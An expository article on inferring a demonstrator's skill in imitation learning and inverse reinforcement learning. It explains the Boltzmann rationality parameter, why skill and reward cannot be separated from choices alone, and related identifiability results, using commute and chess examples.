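# Inferring a demonstrator's skill when learning from demonstrations

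## Learning from demonstrators whose skill is unknown

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a behaviour from recordings of a demonstrator, the person or program carrying it out. Engineers use it where success is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

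The usual definition of imitation learning assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the field as learning from "proficient agents", collectively called the expert. Large datasets rarely meet this assumption. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes driving data from electric cars, where the drivers vary widely in skill and nobody has labelled the good ones. *REALM* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, which companies fine-tune on the work of annotators of uneven reliability. The clearest illustration is the chess example in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022). Somebody training a chess program on a large archive of games knows who played each game, but not which players are grandmasters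 and which are novices. The archive records the move each player made in each position but not how good it was, so the players' skill has to be inferred from the moves themselves.

### The basic terms

A state is a situation in which the demonstrator must act, such as a chess position, and an action is what the demonstrator does there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward is a number measuring how good a state or action is for the demonstrator.

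Rewards arrive step by step, and an action that costs something now may pay off later. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking it:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value also depends on how the demonstrator plays afterwards. For example, giving up a queen loses material, but it has a high Q-value if it forces mate and the demonstrator will play the moves that deliver it.

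Behavioural cloning, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists as the earliest approach to imitation learning, fits a policy to the demonstrated actions as if all of them were equally good. It searches for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, that is, the one that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

over every state and action in the data. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward that would explain the observed behaviour, and can then compute a policy from that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as one between asking how the expert acts and asking why.

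The machine does not receive the reward from outside in either case. Behavioural cloning is also reward-free, meaning that it neither observes nor infers the task's reward function. Reward-free learning may use only states, actions and the demonstrators' identities. The task still has a reward in the sense that some ways of doing it are better than others.

### Ann, Ben and the average driver

Ann and Ben drive the same commute, and every morning each of them picks route A or route B. Over 100 logged days, Ann picks A 73 times and Ben picks it 95 times. The problem has one state and two actions, and one morning's choice doesn't affect the next, so the Q-value of a route is its reward. Suppose for now that A is better than B by ten minutes for both of them.

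Behavioural cloning pools the 200 mornings. The drivers took route A on 168 of them, so the policy that makes the log most probable takes A 84% of the time. The cloned driver wastes 1.6 minutes on an average morning, which is better than Ann's 2.7 but worse than Ben's 0.5, even though the log it learned from includes Ben's nearly faultless driving.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They assume that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given state, and that the machine has unlimited data and reproduces it perfectly. Its policy is then the average of the demonstrators' policies. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the machine's reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards and cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator.

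Behavioural cloning can do worse than learn a policy halfway between a good demonstrator and a bad one. Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two demonstrators, each suboptimal in one state. In the first state, the optimal policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first demonstrator follows this policy, while the second is closer to random, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Cloning averages the two and learns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the third state the demonstrators' roles are reversed, and cloning again averages them. In the second state both demonstrators act optimally, and so does the cloned policy. The cloned policy is therefore suboptimal in two of the three states, even though at least one demonstrator acts optimally in every state.

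Once the machine has learned that A is the more frequent choice, a simple way around the problem is to take A every time, which beats Ben. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, and they tested it on chess. They trained models on games by players rated no higher than a fixed ceiling, then had each model almost always play the move it gave the highest probability. Models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. A model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

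Voting works when demonstrators make different mistakes but agree on good choices. If Ann and Ben are joined by two colleagues who each take A on only 10 mornings in 100, A's share of the log drops to 188 out of 400, or 47%. The majority now favours the slow route, because voting gives Ben's 95 good mornings no more weight than anyone else's.

How much pooling hurts in practice depends on the learner. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people of known experience steer a simulated robot arm. One task was to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. Plain behavioural cloning, trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, succeeded in 58.7% of attempts. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two worst operators lowered this to 46.7%. But the same addition improved a variant of cloning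 whose policy also uses recent observations, from 66.0% to 73.3%. Mandlekar and colleagues stress that people do not act on the current observation alone, so a policy with memory fits them better. Recent motion may also reveal whose style the policy is following, which would reduce the averaging across operators. The worst operators' demonstrations were still less useful than good ones, since the same variant reached 84.0% with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator.

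### Why Ann takes the other route

The natural remedy is to trust Ben more than Ann, but that requires some reason to think he is the better driver. The only evidence in the log is the gap between 73 and 95, which has several possible explanations.

Ann may be less skilled than Ben, wanting the fast route as much as he does but misjudging more often which one it is. Or she may care less about losing ten minutes, and so give the choice little thought. Or she may want something different. If Route B passes a bakery, for example, and she needs bread on about one morning in four, then she has made no mistakes in 100 days, and the log simply does not record her errand.

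Whether the Ann who buys bread counts as skilled depends on the definition, and the literature uses two. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own objective, which makes her an expert. Beliaev and colleagues measure how close a demonstrator comes to a single best policy for everybody, and by that standard she is worse than Ben. The choice of definition matters a great deal on a commute, where people can want different things, but less when all the demonstrators want the same thing, as chess players mostly do. As Carreno-Medrano and colleagues put it, a person's policy encodes preferences and level of expertise at the same time, and an observer sees only the policy.

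### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference is a standard way to infer hidden causes like these from behaviour. It begins with a prior, the probability the observer gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

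Suppose everyone agrees that A is the better route and that Ann wants the better route. She is either a careful driver, who picks the better route 95% of the time, or a careless one, who picks it 70% of the time. In her first ten mornings she takes A seven times. A particular sequence of seven As and three Bs has probability $0.95^7 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.00009$ if she is careful and $0.70^7 \times 0.30^3 \approx 0.0022$ if she is careless, about 25 times as much. An observer who started with even odds is now 96% sure that Ann is careless, and one who started out 90% sure that she was careful is now 74% sure that she is careless. After all 100 mornings the likelihoods differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, so the observer's starting odds hardly matter.

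This calculation depends on the figures of 95% and 70%, which were assumed, not taken from the log. They are a model of how skill affects action. Without such a model, we can't compute a likelihood or draw any particular conclusion from Ann's 73 mornings. Most work on inferring skill replaces the two assumed figures with a formula, usually the Boltzmann model, in which a single number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably a person picks the option with the higher Q-value.

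The calculation also took Ann's aims as given. An observer who knows neither her aims nor her skill has to put a prior on both together. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues write the posterior as

$$P(\theta,\beta\mid \text{data})\ \propto\ P(\text{data}\mid \theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta)$$

where θ stands for the weights that the person puts on various features of the task, such as minutes saved or bread bought. (Their own β is a temperature, the inverse of the one here.) The posterior can only spread over the hypotheses that somebody has put in. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues warn that a robot reasoning over a fixed list may meet a person whom nothing on the list explains well. If bread is not among the features, Ann will come out as a careless driver, and more mornings will only make the observer surer of it.

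### Identifiable, or merely hard to estimate

An observer of Ann and Ben can be uncertain in two quite different ways. The first has to do with sample size. From 100 mornings, the rate at which Ann takes A in the long run is known only roughly, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. After 10,000 mornings at the same rate the interval would be less than a percentage point either side of 73%. (The gap between Ann and Ben is already much too wide to be luck.)

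More observations may not reduce uncertainty about why she takes B at all. Suppose that lack of skill and lack of interest both predict route A on 73% of mornings. Then whichever route she takes each morning is equally likely under both explanations, and after 10,000 mornings the odds between them are the same as in the prior.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The term comes from econometrics, and *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits it to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 called for clearly separating the problems of finite samples from the limits on what anyone could infer from infinitely many observations. In the textbook example, given in *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), the price and quantity of a good depend on both supply and demand, so a plot of past prices and quantities need not trace out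 either curve. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards because it was actually the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Reward and skill pose a similar problem because each recorded action depends on both.

Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data came about. Whether skill is identifiable therefore depends on the data and the assumptions. The analyst can identify how often Ann takes A from the log by assuming only that her habits are stable, but to identify her skill, the analyst must also know or assume something about what she wants and how much she wants it.

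### A good policy or a correct account

Whether that is a problem depends on what the learner is for. If the machine only has to drive the commute, and Ann and Ben both want to arrive early, it doesn't have to determine whether Ann is unskilled or indifferent. Route A is better on either explanation, so the machine should take it every morning. It only has to learn whose choices to rely on, or which route is better, and it can be wrong about Ann without driving any worse. If one of them wanted to stop at the bakery, however, the best route would depend on whose errand the machine was running.

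A policy for changed circumstances needs more than a log of past choices. If the council closes route A and opens a route C, the log has no examples of anyone choosing C, so a cloned policy has no data about that choice. Someone who knows what Ann values can still work out what she would want. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give this as a main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, since once the reward has been inferred, ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy for new conditions.

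The most demanding use is to help Ann herself. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest, for example, that a robot could adjust how much assistance it offers to a person's expertise. If Ann turns towards B, a navigation assistant has to decide whether to advise her against it. The advice saves her ten minutes if she has misjudged the traffic, but it is a nuisance if she doesn't care about ten minutes, and it sends her the wrong way if she needs bread.

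## The rationality parameter as a measure of skill

The calculation for Ann used fixed success rates of 95% and 70%. Real mistakes depend on what they cost. Somebody who often confuses two routes a minute apart will rarely confuse two that are an hour apart. The Boltzmann model allows for this by tying the probability of each action to its Q-value:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

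The sum runs over every action $b$ that the demonstrator could take in state $s$. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action's probability approaches 1. If there are only two actions and their Q-values differ by $d$, the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$.

The formula comes from a theory of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other options. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, they still do when juice is added to the menu. It follows that each item has a positive weight, and that people choose items in proportion to their weights. Setting the weight to $e^{\beta Q}$ gives the Boltzmann model. As *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out, Luce's derivation needs choice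 data from every possible menu, which most experiments can't collect. A log of demonstrations doesn't contain this data either, so people who infer skill from one mostly have to assume that the rule holds.

Two quite different accounts of a person lead to this same formula. She may misjudge the value of each option by a random amount and take whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow what statisticians call a double exponential distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann model, with a larger β for smaller errors. Or she may be able to tell which option is best, but only by paying attention, which costs her something. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) call such people "rationally imprecise", because they balance the value of the outcomes against the cost of making their choices less random. In symbols, such a person picks the probabilities $P(a)$ that maximise

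$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)+\frac{1}{\beta}H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all the options are equally likely. The solution is again the Boltzmann model, but $1/\beta$ now sets the penalty for choosing more precisely.

### Two versions of inverse reinforcement learning

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir used the formula to infer a reward from behaviour. They scored each action by its optimal Q-value, $Q^*$, which is the action's value if the demonstrator acts optimally afterwards. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy. The likelihood of the whole log is then the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the recorded actions, and combining it with a prior over rewards gives the posterior.

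Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as the "degree of confidence we have" in the demonstrator's ability to choose actions of high value. So in this paper the parameter represents the observer's opinion of the demonstrator's skill, not a measurement of it. They concede in a footnote that α ought to be among the unknowns, but they fix its value for simplicity. Their experiments fit this reading. One simulated demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that they kept from quite reaching the optimal policy, and another planned slightly too few steps ahead. As far as the description goes, neither chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, so there was no true β to recover.

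In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential formula to whole paths instead of single actions, making a path's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. They derived this formula by looking for a distribution over paths whose averages, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions match, so they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require.

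Ziebart and colleagues' model has no separate rationality parameter β. Multiplying all the reward weights by ten makes the best path far more probable, so the weights encode both what drivers want and how reliably they pursue it. They fitted one set of weights to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, so the model could not represent differences in skill between drivers.

The two models can assign different probabilities even when every option is equally good. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes to work. At the first junction, one road leads straight to work and the other later splits into two. The action-by-action model with $Q^*$ gives each road 50%, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. On 7,403 taxi trips that Ziebart and colleagues had held back for testing, the path model's most likely route covered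 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the approach to settings where chance affects what happens after each action. The result is a rule for single actions again, but with "soft" Q-values. With β and γ written out, which they leave implicit, these satisfy

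$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\right],\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Replacing $V_{\text{soft}}$ by the value of the best action gives $Q^*$ back. On the way to work, with β = 1, the road that splits later gains a bonus of log 2, or about 0.69, for leading to two routes. This makes it twice as likely as the direct road, and each route gets its third.

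*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) use another version, which computes Q-values under the demonstrator's own Boltzmann policy. The modelled demonstrator therefore allows for mistakes they will make later. Such a policy is not always unique, though Cundy and Filan report that this caused no problems in practice.

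The choice of Q-value matters for judging skill. For example, a chess novice with β = 0.05 can make a quiet move worth 5 points or sacrifice the queen. After the sacrifice only two moves are possible, one worth 10 points and one worth −10, and the novice chooses the good one 73% of the time.

| Q-value | What it assumes about the follow-up | Value of the sacrifice | Chance that the novice sacrifices |
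|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The novice always finds the good move | 10 | 56% |
| Under the novice's own policy | The novice finds it 73% of the time | 4.6 | 50% |
| Soft | As above, plus a bonus for entropy | 16.3 | 64% |

Declining the sacrifice is a five-point mistake under optimal Q-values, but marginally the right decision under Q-values for the novice's own policy, because the novice would too often misplay the follow-up. The soft value is higher than any reward the sacrifice could bring, because the entropy bonus is large when β is small. A β fitted with one kind of Q-value therefore can't be compared with a β fitted with another, even for the same games and reward.

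### Inferring β when the reward is known

If the reward is known, the observer can infer β with a short calculation. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in value, the observer initially thinks β = 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely, and the demonstrator picks the better action in nine of ten choices. The likelihood of a particular sequence of such choices is $p^9(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the better action.

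| β | Probability of the better action | Likelihood of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.0160 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0306 | 0.64 |

Ten choices are enough to make pure guessing implausible, but they leave considerable doubt about whether β is 1 or 3. If β could take any value, the best fit would be log 9, about 2.2. If all ten choices were correct, there would be no best fit, because the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, and only the prior would keep the estimate finite.

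The exponent βQ has to be a pure number, so β has the unit "one over reward". Ann and Ben faced a difference of ten minutes, so Ann's 73% corresponds to a β of about 0.10 per minute (6 per hour) and Ben's 95% to about 0.29 per minute (18 per hour). A β per minute of driving can't be compared with a β per pawn in chess. Even comparing Ann with Ben assumes that a minute is worth the same to both, since doubling a person's reward and halving her β leaves every prediction unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir correctly remark that rescaling the rewards does not alter the optimal policy, but if α stays fixed, it does alter how erratic the demonstrator is in their model.

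Unlike a success rate alone, a fitted β also predicts how often a driver will choose the better route as the time difference between routes changes. If the routes were one minute apart, Ben should take the better one only 57% of the time and Ann 52%. At thirty minutes apart, Ben should almost never go wrong, and Ann should be right 95% of the time. Moderately difficult choices best distinguish the two drivers, since both nearly guess on the hardest choices and get the easiest right. The predictions also help test the model. If Ben's mistakes were just as common at thirty minutes as at one, no single β would describe him, and an expertise weight, which makes large mistakes as likely as small ones, might do better.

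### Four people whom β misjudges

A grandmaster playing casual games on a train may be able to find the best move but not bother to find or play it. If the observer assumes that the grandmaster values each game as much as a tournament game, the estimated β will be low. This estimate fairly describes the grandmaster's play in those games but understates what the grandmaster can do.

Raising the stakes might show which of the two accounts of the Boltzmann model applies to a demonstrator. If the randomness comes from saving effort, as Steverson and colleagues propose, a prize for winning makes precision worth the effort, and play improves. If it comes from misjudging positions, the prize raises the value of good moves and misjudged ones alike, and play stays the same. A log in which the stakes never change fits both accounts equally well.

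Suppose a novice always falls for the same trap. She meets ten kinds of position, each with a good and a bad move that differ in value by 1, and she always plays nine of them correctly and the tenth wrongly. One game of each gives nine good choices out of ten, so the posterior is exactly the one in the table above. Averaging over that posterior, the observer gives her an 87% chance of avoiding the trap next time, but her real chance is zero. More games would make the observer surer of β without correcting this error, because the formula cannot represent mistakes concentrated in one kind of position. A teacher who read her β as general unreliability would have her practise everything, although she only needs to learn to avoid the one trap.

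Behaviour like hers need not involve ignorance. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe somebody who buys a gym membership (a reward of −1) and could then exercise (−16) and later enjoy the benefit (30). This person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. At the outset the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. The same thing would happen every time, yet a Boltzmann model with ordinary discounting can only account for it as noise.

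The β inferred for a demonstrator depends on the reward the observer assumes. Suppose a chess player needs a draw to win a tournament, so she turns down promising attacks and steers for level positions. An observer who assumes she is trying to win the game will infer a low β, because many of her moves reduce her chances of winning. The same moves may be close to perfect for avoiding a loss, so an observer who assumes that goal will infer a higher β from identical play.

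### Skill or confidence in the model

If β falls whenever the observer assumes the wrong goal, as with the draw-seeker, the observer can treat a low β as a warning. Some robotics researchers use β this way to detect misspecification, a difference between the assumed model of a person and how that person really behaves.

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm towards the table while it is carrying a cup. The robot has a list of things the person might care about, such as keeping the cup upright and taking a short path, and it works out how large β would have to be for each entry to explain the push. If an entry explains the push with a high β, it is probably what the person cares about, and the robot updates its objective accordingly. If every entry needs a β near zero, the person more likely cares about something not on the list, and the robot should learn little from the push. An ordinary Bayesian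 robot with a fixed, high β would settle on the least bad entry and act on it. The same idea applies to predicting movement: when a pedestrian stops behaving as expected, a lower β spreads out the predicted paths, and a cautious robot leaves more room.

On this reading, β describes how well a model fits a person, which Ann's case shows is far from a measure of skill. To an observer who knows only the travel times, her β is about 0.10 per minute. If the observer then learns that she needed bread on exactly the 27 mornings when she took route B, her choices become perfectly predictable and no finite β is large enough to fit them, even though her driving hasn't changed.

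The two readings lead to similar behavior in a machine that only has to decide how much to rely on the demonstrator's choices, since a low β means learning less from her in either case. They conflict when a machine, like the navigation assistant, has to decide whether to correct her. Ramachandran and Amir's parameter falls between the readings because it represents the observer's confidence, but in the demonstrator's ability rather than in the observer's own list of goals.

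### When one fixed number is not enough

Even when the observer is right about the goal, using a single β assumes that a person is equally reliable in every state. A chess player may play endgames well and openings badly. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), computed from features of the state. Beliaev and colleagues also let expertise vary by state, using expertise weights. Because Lerner multiplies the cost of each state by β(s), the two factors can't be told apart with a single demonstrator. The proposed solution is to study several people who share one goal and let only their β(s) differ.

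There is little evidence for this so far. Lerner recovered the right parameters from simulated behaviour in a small grid world, but did not run most of the planned experiments, including those on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game. The formula may also not quite capture skill. Because β(s) multiplies the cost of being in a state, setting it to zero describes somebody who doesn't mind passing through that state, rather than somebody who makes bad decisions there. Putting β(s) in front of the Q-values of the actions available in s would come closer to the ordinary idea of being bad at openings.

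People also improve as they go. Ramachandran and Amir assume an unchanging policy, which rules this out, and Giles and Chan measured how much that assumption hurts inference. Their simulated learner starts with no idea what any action is worth and revises its estimates after every attempt at crossing an icy grid. There were 25 possible rewards, so an observer who guessed would be right 4% of the time. After 181 attempts, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The early attempts caused most of the error, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

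Giles and Chan propose modelling the learning as well. For each candidate reward, the observer simulates how the demonstrator's estimates would have developed and compares the predicted choices with the real ones. In most of their tests, this worked even when the observer had the details of the learning process wrong. A learner can even reveal more about the reward than an expert. In one small environment, they designed the rewards so that a fixed policy would look identical under all of them, but an observer could still find the true reward from how a learner changed its behaviour after seeing results. In these simulations, β stays the same from the first attempt to the last and only the estimates of what actions are worth improve, so β leaves out a large part of what anyone would call skill.

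Errors of execution raise a different problem. A darts player may aim at the right spot and miss, and understanding the scoring better wouldn't help. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, reaching for an apple yields a banana with probability ε, and reaching for a banana yields an apple equally often. Suppose an apple is worth 1 more than a banana, and the demonstrator has β = 3 and knows about the slips. With no slips, the demonstrator reaches for the apple 95% of the time. With ε = 0.3, the two actions differ in expected value by only 0.4, so the demonstrator reaches for the apple 77% of the time, even though the quality of the decisions hasn't changed. An observer who sees which fruit the demonstrator reaches for but overlooks the slips fits a β of 1.2. An observer who sees only which fruit the demonstrator ends up with sees an apple 61% of the time and fits a β of 0.44.

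The remedy is to give execution its own parameter, separate from the choice rule. Ziebart and colleagues do this in a pursuit game on a four-by-four grid, where each of three players has a "mobility", the probability that an attempted move succeeds. The observer knows the mobilities and has to infer only the players' aims. If execution skill is also unknown, the observer has to infer it together with β. In darts, the observer would consider various amounts of scatter around the point of aim and work out the best target for each. Otherwise, an imprecise thrower who sensibly picks a safer target will seem to have chosen badly.

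The last objection concerns Luce's assumption about menus. Ann takes route A 73% of the time, odds of 2.7 to 1. Suppose that the analyst's map lists route B twice, once for each lane. Luce's rule keeps the odds of A against each lane at 2.7 to 1, so A's predicted share drops to 57%. Fitting the model to Ann's real record on this map gives a β of 0.17 per minute instead of 0.10, which makes her appear more skilled when only the map has changed. The problem arises because the Boltzmann model obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that other options should not affect the odds between two. Cundy and Filan, who trace the problem to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, mistakenly describe the model as violating this principle.

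One fix is to divide each option's weight by its number of near-copies. The two lanes of route B then share the weight of one road, and Ann's β returns to 0.10. A robot arm's possible movements vary continuously, so a measure of similarity has to replace the count. The same reasoning applies to the three equal routes to work. If the two that separate late are nearly the same road, the action-by-action model's 50–25–25 split is the more sensible prediction, although Ziebart and colleagues regard it as a defect.

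Which options count as separate depends on how the demonstrator sees them. Cundy and Filan note that somebody crossing a city chooses between familiar methods, such as walking or taking a taxi, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. They therefore model the demonstrator as using the Boltzmann rule to choose among whole habitual plans as well as single steps. In Wikispeedia, a game in which people follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another, their model predicted players' targets considerably better than the standard model.

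## Why choices alone do not separate skill from reward

An observer who knows the reward can roughly estimate β from ten choices. If the reward is also unknown, no number of choices is enough, because of the scale ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by any number $c$ greater than 0 and dividing β by $c$ leaves the probability of every action in every state unchanged, so choices cannot distinguish the original reward and β from the rescaled ones.

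For optimal Q-values the proof takes a few lines. A policy's total reward is a sum of rewards, so multiplying them all by $c$ multiplies the total by $c$. The best policy remains the best, and $Q^*$ becomes $cQ^*$. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and $Q^*$, and

$$\frac{\beta}{c}\cdot cQ^*(s,a)=\beta Q^*(s,a)$$

Soft Q-values need another step, because β also appears in their definition. Let us guess that they too are multiplied by $c$. The soft value of a state is then

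$$\frac{c}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\frac{\beta}{c}\,cQ_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}=c\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}=cV_{\text{soft}}(s)$$

Putting this into the other soft equation gives $cr+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[cV_{\text{soft}}]=cQ_{\text{soft}}$, which confirms the guess. The equations have no other solution (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*), so β and $c$ cancel here as well.

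Ann's odds of taking route A are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of these odds is about 1. Under the Boltzmann model, this number equals β times the difference in reward between the routes. Ten minutes may be worth £1 to Ann, with a β of 1 per pound, or 50p, with a β of 2 per pound. In the first case, she cares twice as much about ten minutes and is half as precise as in the second. Switching from pounds to pence would also change both numbers, but it would describe the same Ann.

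More varied choices don't separate skill from reward. Suppose the log did record which mornings Ann needs bread, and that she takes A 73% of the time when she needs none and B 73% of the time when she does. Her choices on the mornings when she needs none imply that β times the value of ten minutes is 1. On the other mornings, the loaf has to outweigh the ten minutes by the same margin, so β times the value of a loaf is 2. β cancels when we divide the second product by the first, so a loaf is worth twenty minutes to her. Her choices therefore identify the rate at which she trades bread for time, but not how much she cares about either.

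### What the prior decides

A Bayesian observer still gets an answer. Suppose ten minutes can be worth 50p, £1 or £2 to Ann, and β can be 0.5, 1 or 2 per pound. The nine combinations give these chances of her taking route A:

| Value of ten minutes | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| £1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| £2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A very large log in which Ann takes A 73% of the time rules out six of the nine pairs. The remaining three predict each morning's choice equally well, so they keep their prior odds relative to one another. If all nine pairs started out equally likely, β is still equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2.

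Another observer believes that most people value their time highly, and gives £2 a prior probability of 80% and the other two values 10% each. This observer has no opinion about β, and starts with a third on each value. After the same log, the probability that β is 0.5 rises from 33% to 80%, so the observer now thinks Ann is probably unskilled. But the log established only the product of β and the value of her time, and the 80% comes from the observer's prior on that value.

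The observer can also become falsely certain because the list leaves out some values. If Ann had taken A on 98% of mornings, only the bottom right pair would fit, and the observer would become sure that β is 2. Adding £4 to the possible values of ten minutes would make the observer uncertain again.

Smoother priors lead to the same problem. Suppose the logarithms of β and of the value of ten minutes have independent normal priors, equally wide and centred on β = 1 and £1. The observer expects Ben's log-odds for route A to be near 1, but they are about 3. Unlimited data fix the product of β and the value of ten minutes at 3, and the observer attributes the difference equally to the two factors, giving each a posterior median of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The standard deviation of log β falls by 29%, and more data cannot reduce it further. An observer who had been much surer about the value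 of time than about skill would have attributed nearly all of the difference to Ben's skill.

### What a known β leaves open

If somebody told the observer Ann's β, the value of ten minutes would follow at once. In a task with several steps, some ambiguity would remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work with the soft model and a known β. They prove that the rewards compatible with a policy are exactly those of the form

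$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Whichever $v$ the observer picks becomes the soft value function of the resulting reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. Not knowing β frees one more. On Ann's commute, with one state and two routes, those two free numbers are the general level of both rewards and their scale.

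The part of the formula that contains $v$ is an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward by means of a function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and $\Phi$ is 10 on one bridge and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward, Ann gains 9 for driving on to the bridge and loses 10 for driving off it at the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain, leaving the bridge as attractive as before. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so Ann's choice probabilities stay the same. An observer therefore can't tell from her driving whether she likes reaching the bridge and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about either.

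When the reward depends on where an action leads, it can be redistributed over next states, which means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. Suppose route A is clear on 80% of mornings and jammed on the rest. A driver who gets 10 for a clear run and −10 for a jam averages 6 on this route. So does a driver who prefers jams and gets 5 for a clear run and 10 for a jam. Both choose before they know the traffic, so only the average affects their choices. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

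Skalse and colleagues prove that, if β is known, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. This holds for both optimal and soft Q-values. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, redistribution no longer adds any ambiguity.

A perfect demonstrator would reveal less about the reward than one who makes mistakes. Someone who always takes the best of three routes never shows whether the second is better than the third. A Boltzmann driver who takes them 70, 20 and 10 times in 100 does, because worse mistakes are rarer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that optimal behaviour does not in general determine how all the policies rank, except when there is only one state and two actions.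 However, the extra information in the mistakes is only as reliable as the model of them. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about people's noisy comparisons of two courses of action, where the exact form of the noise shows how much better one option is.

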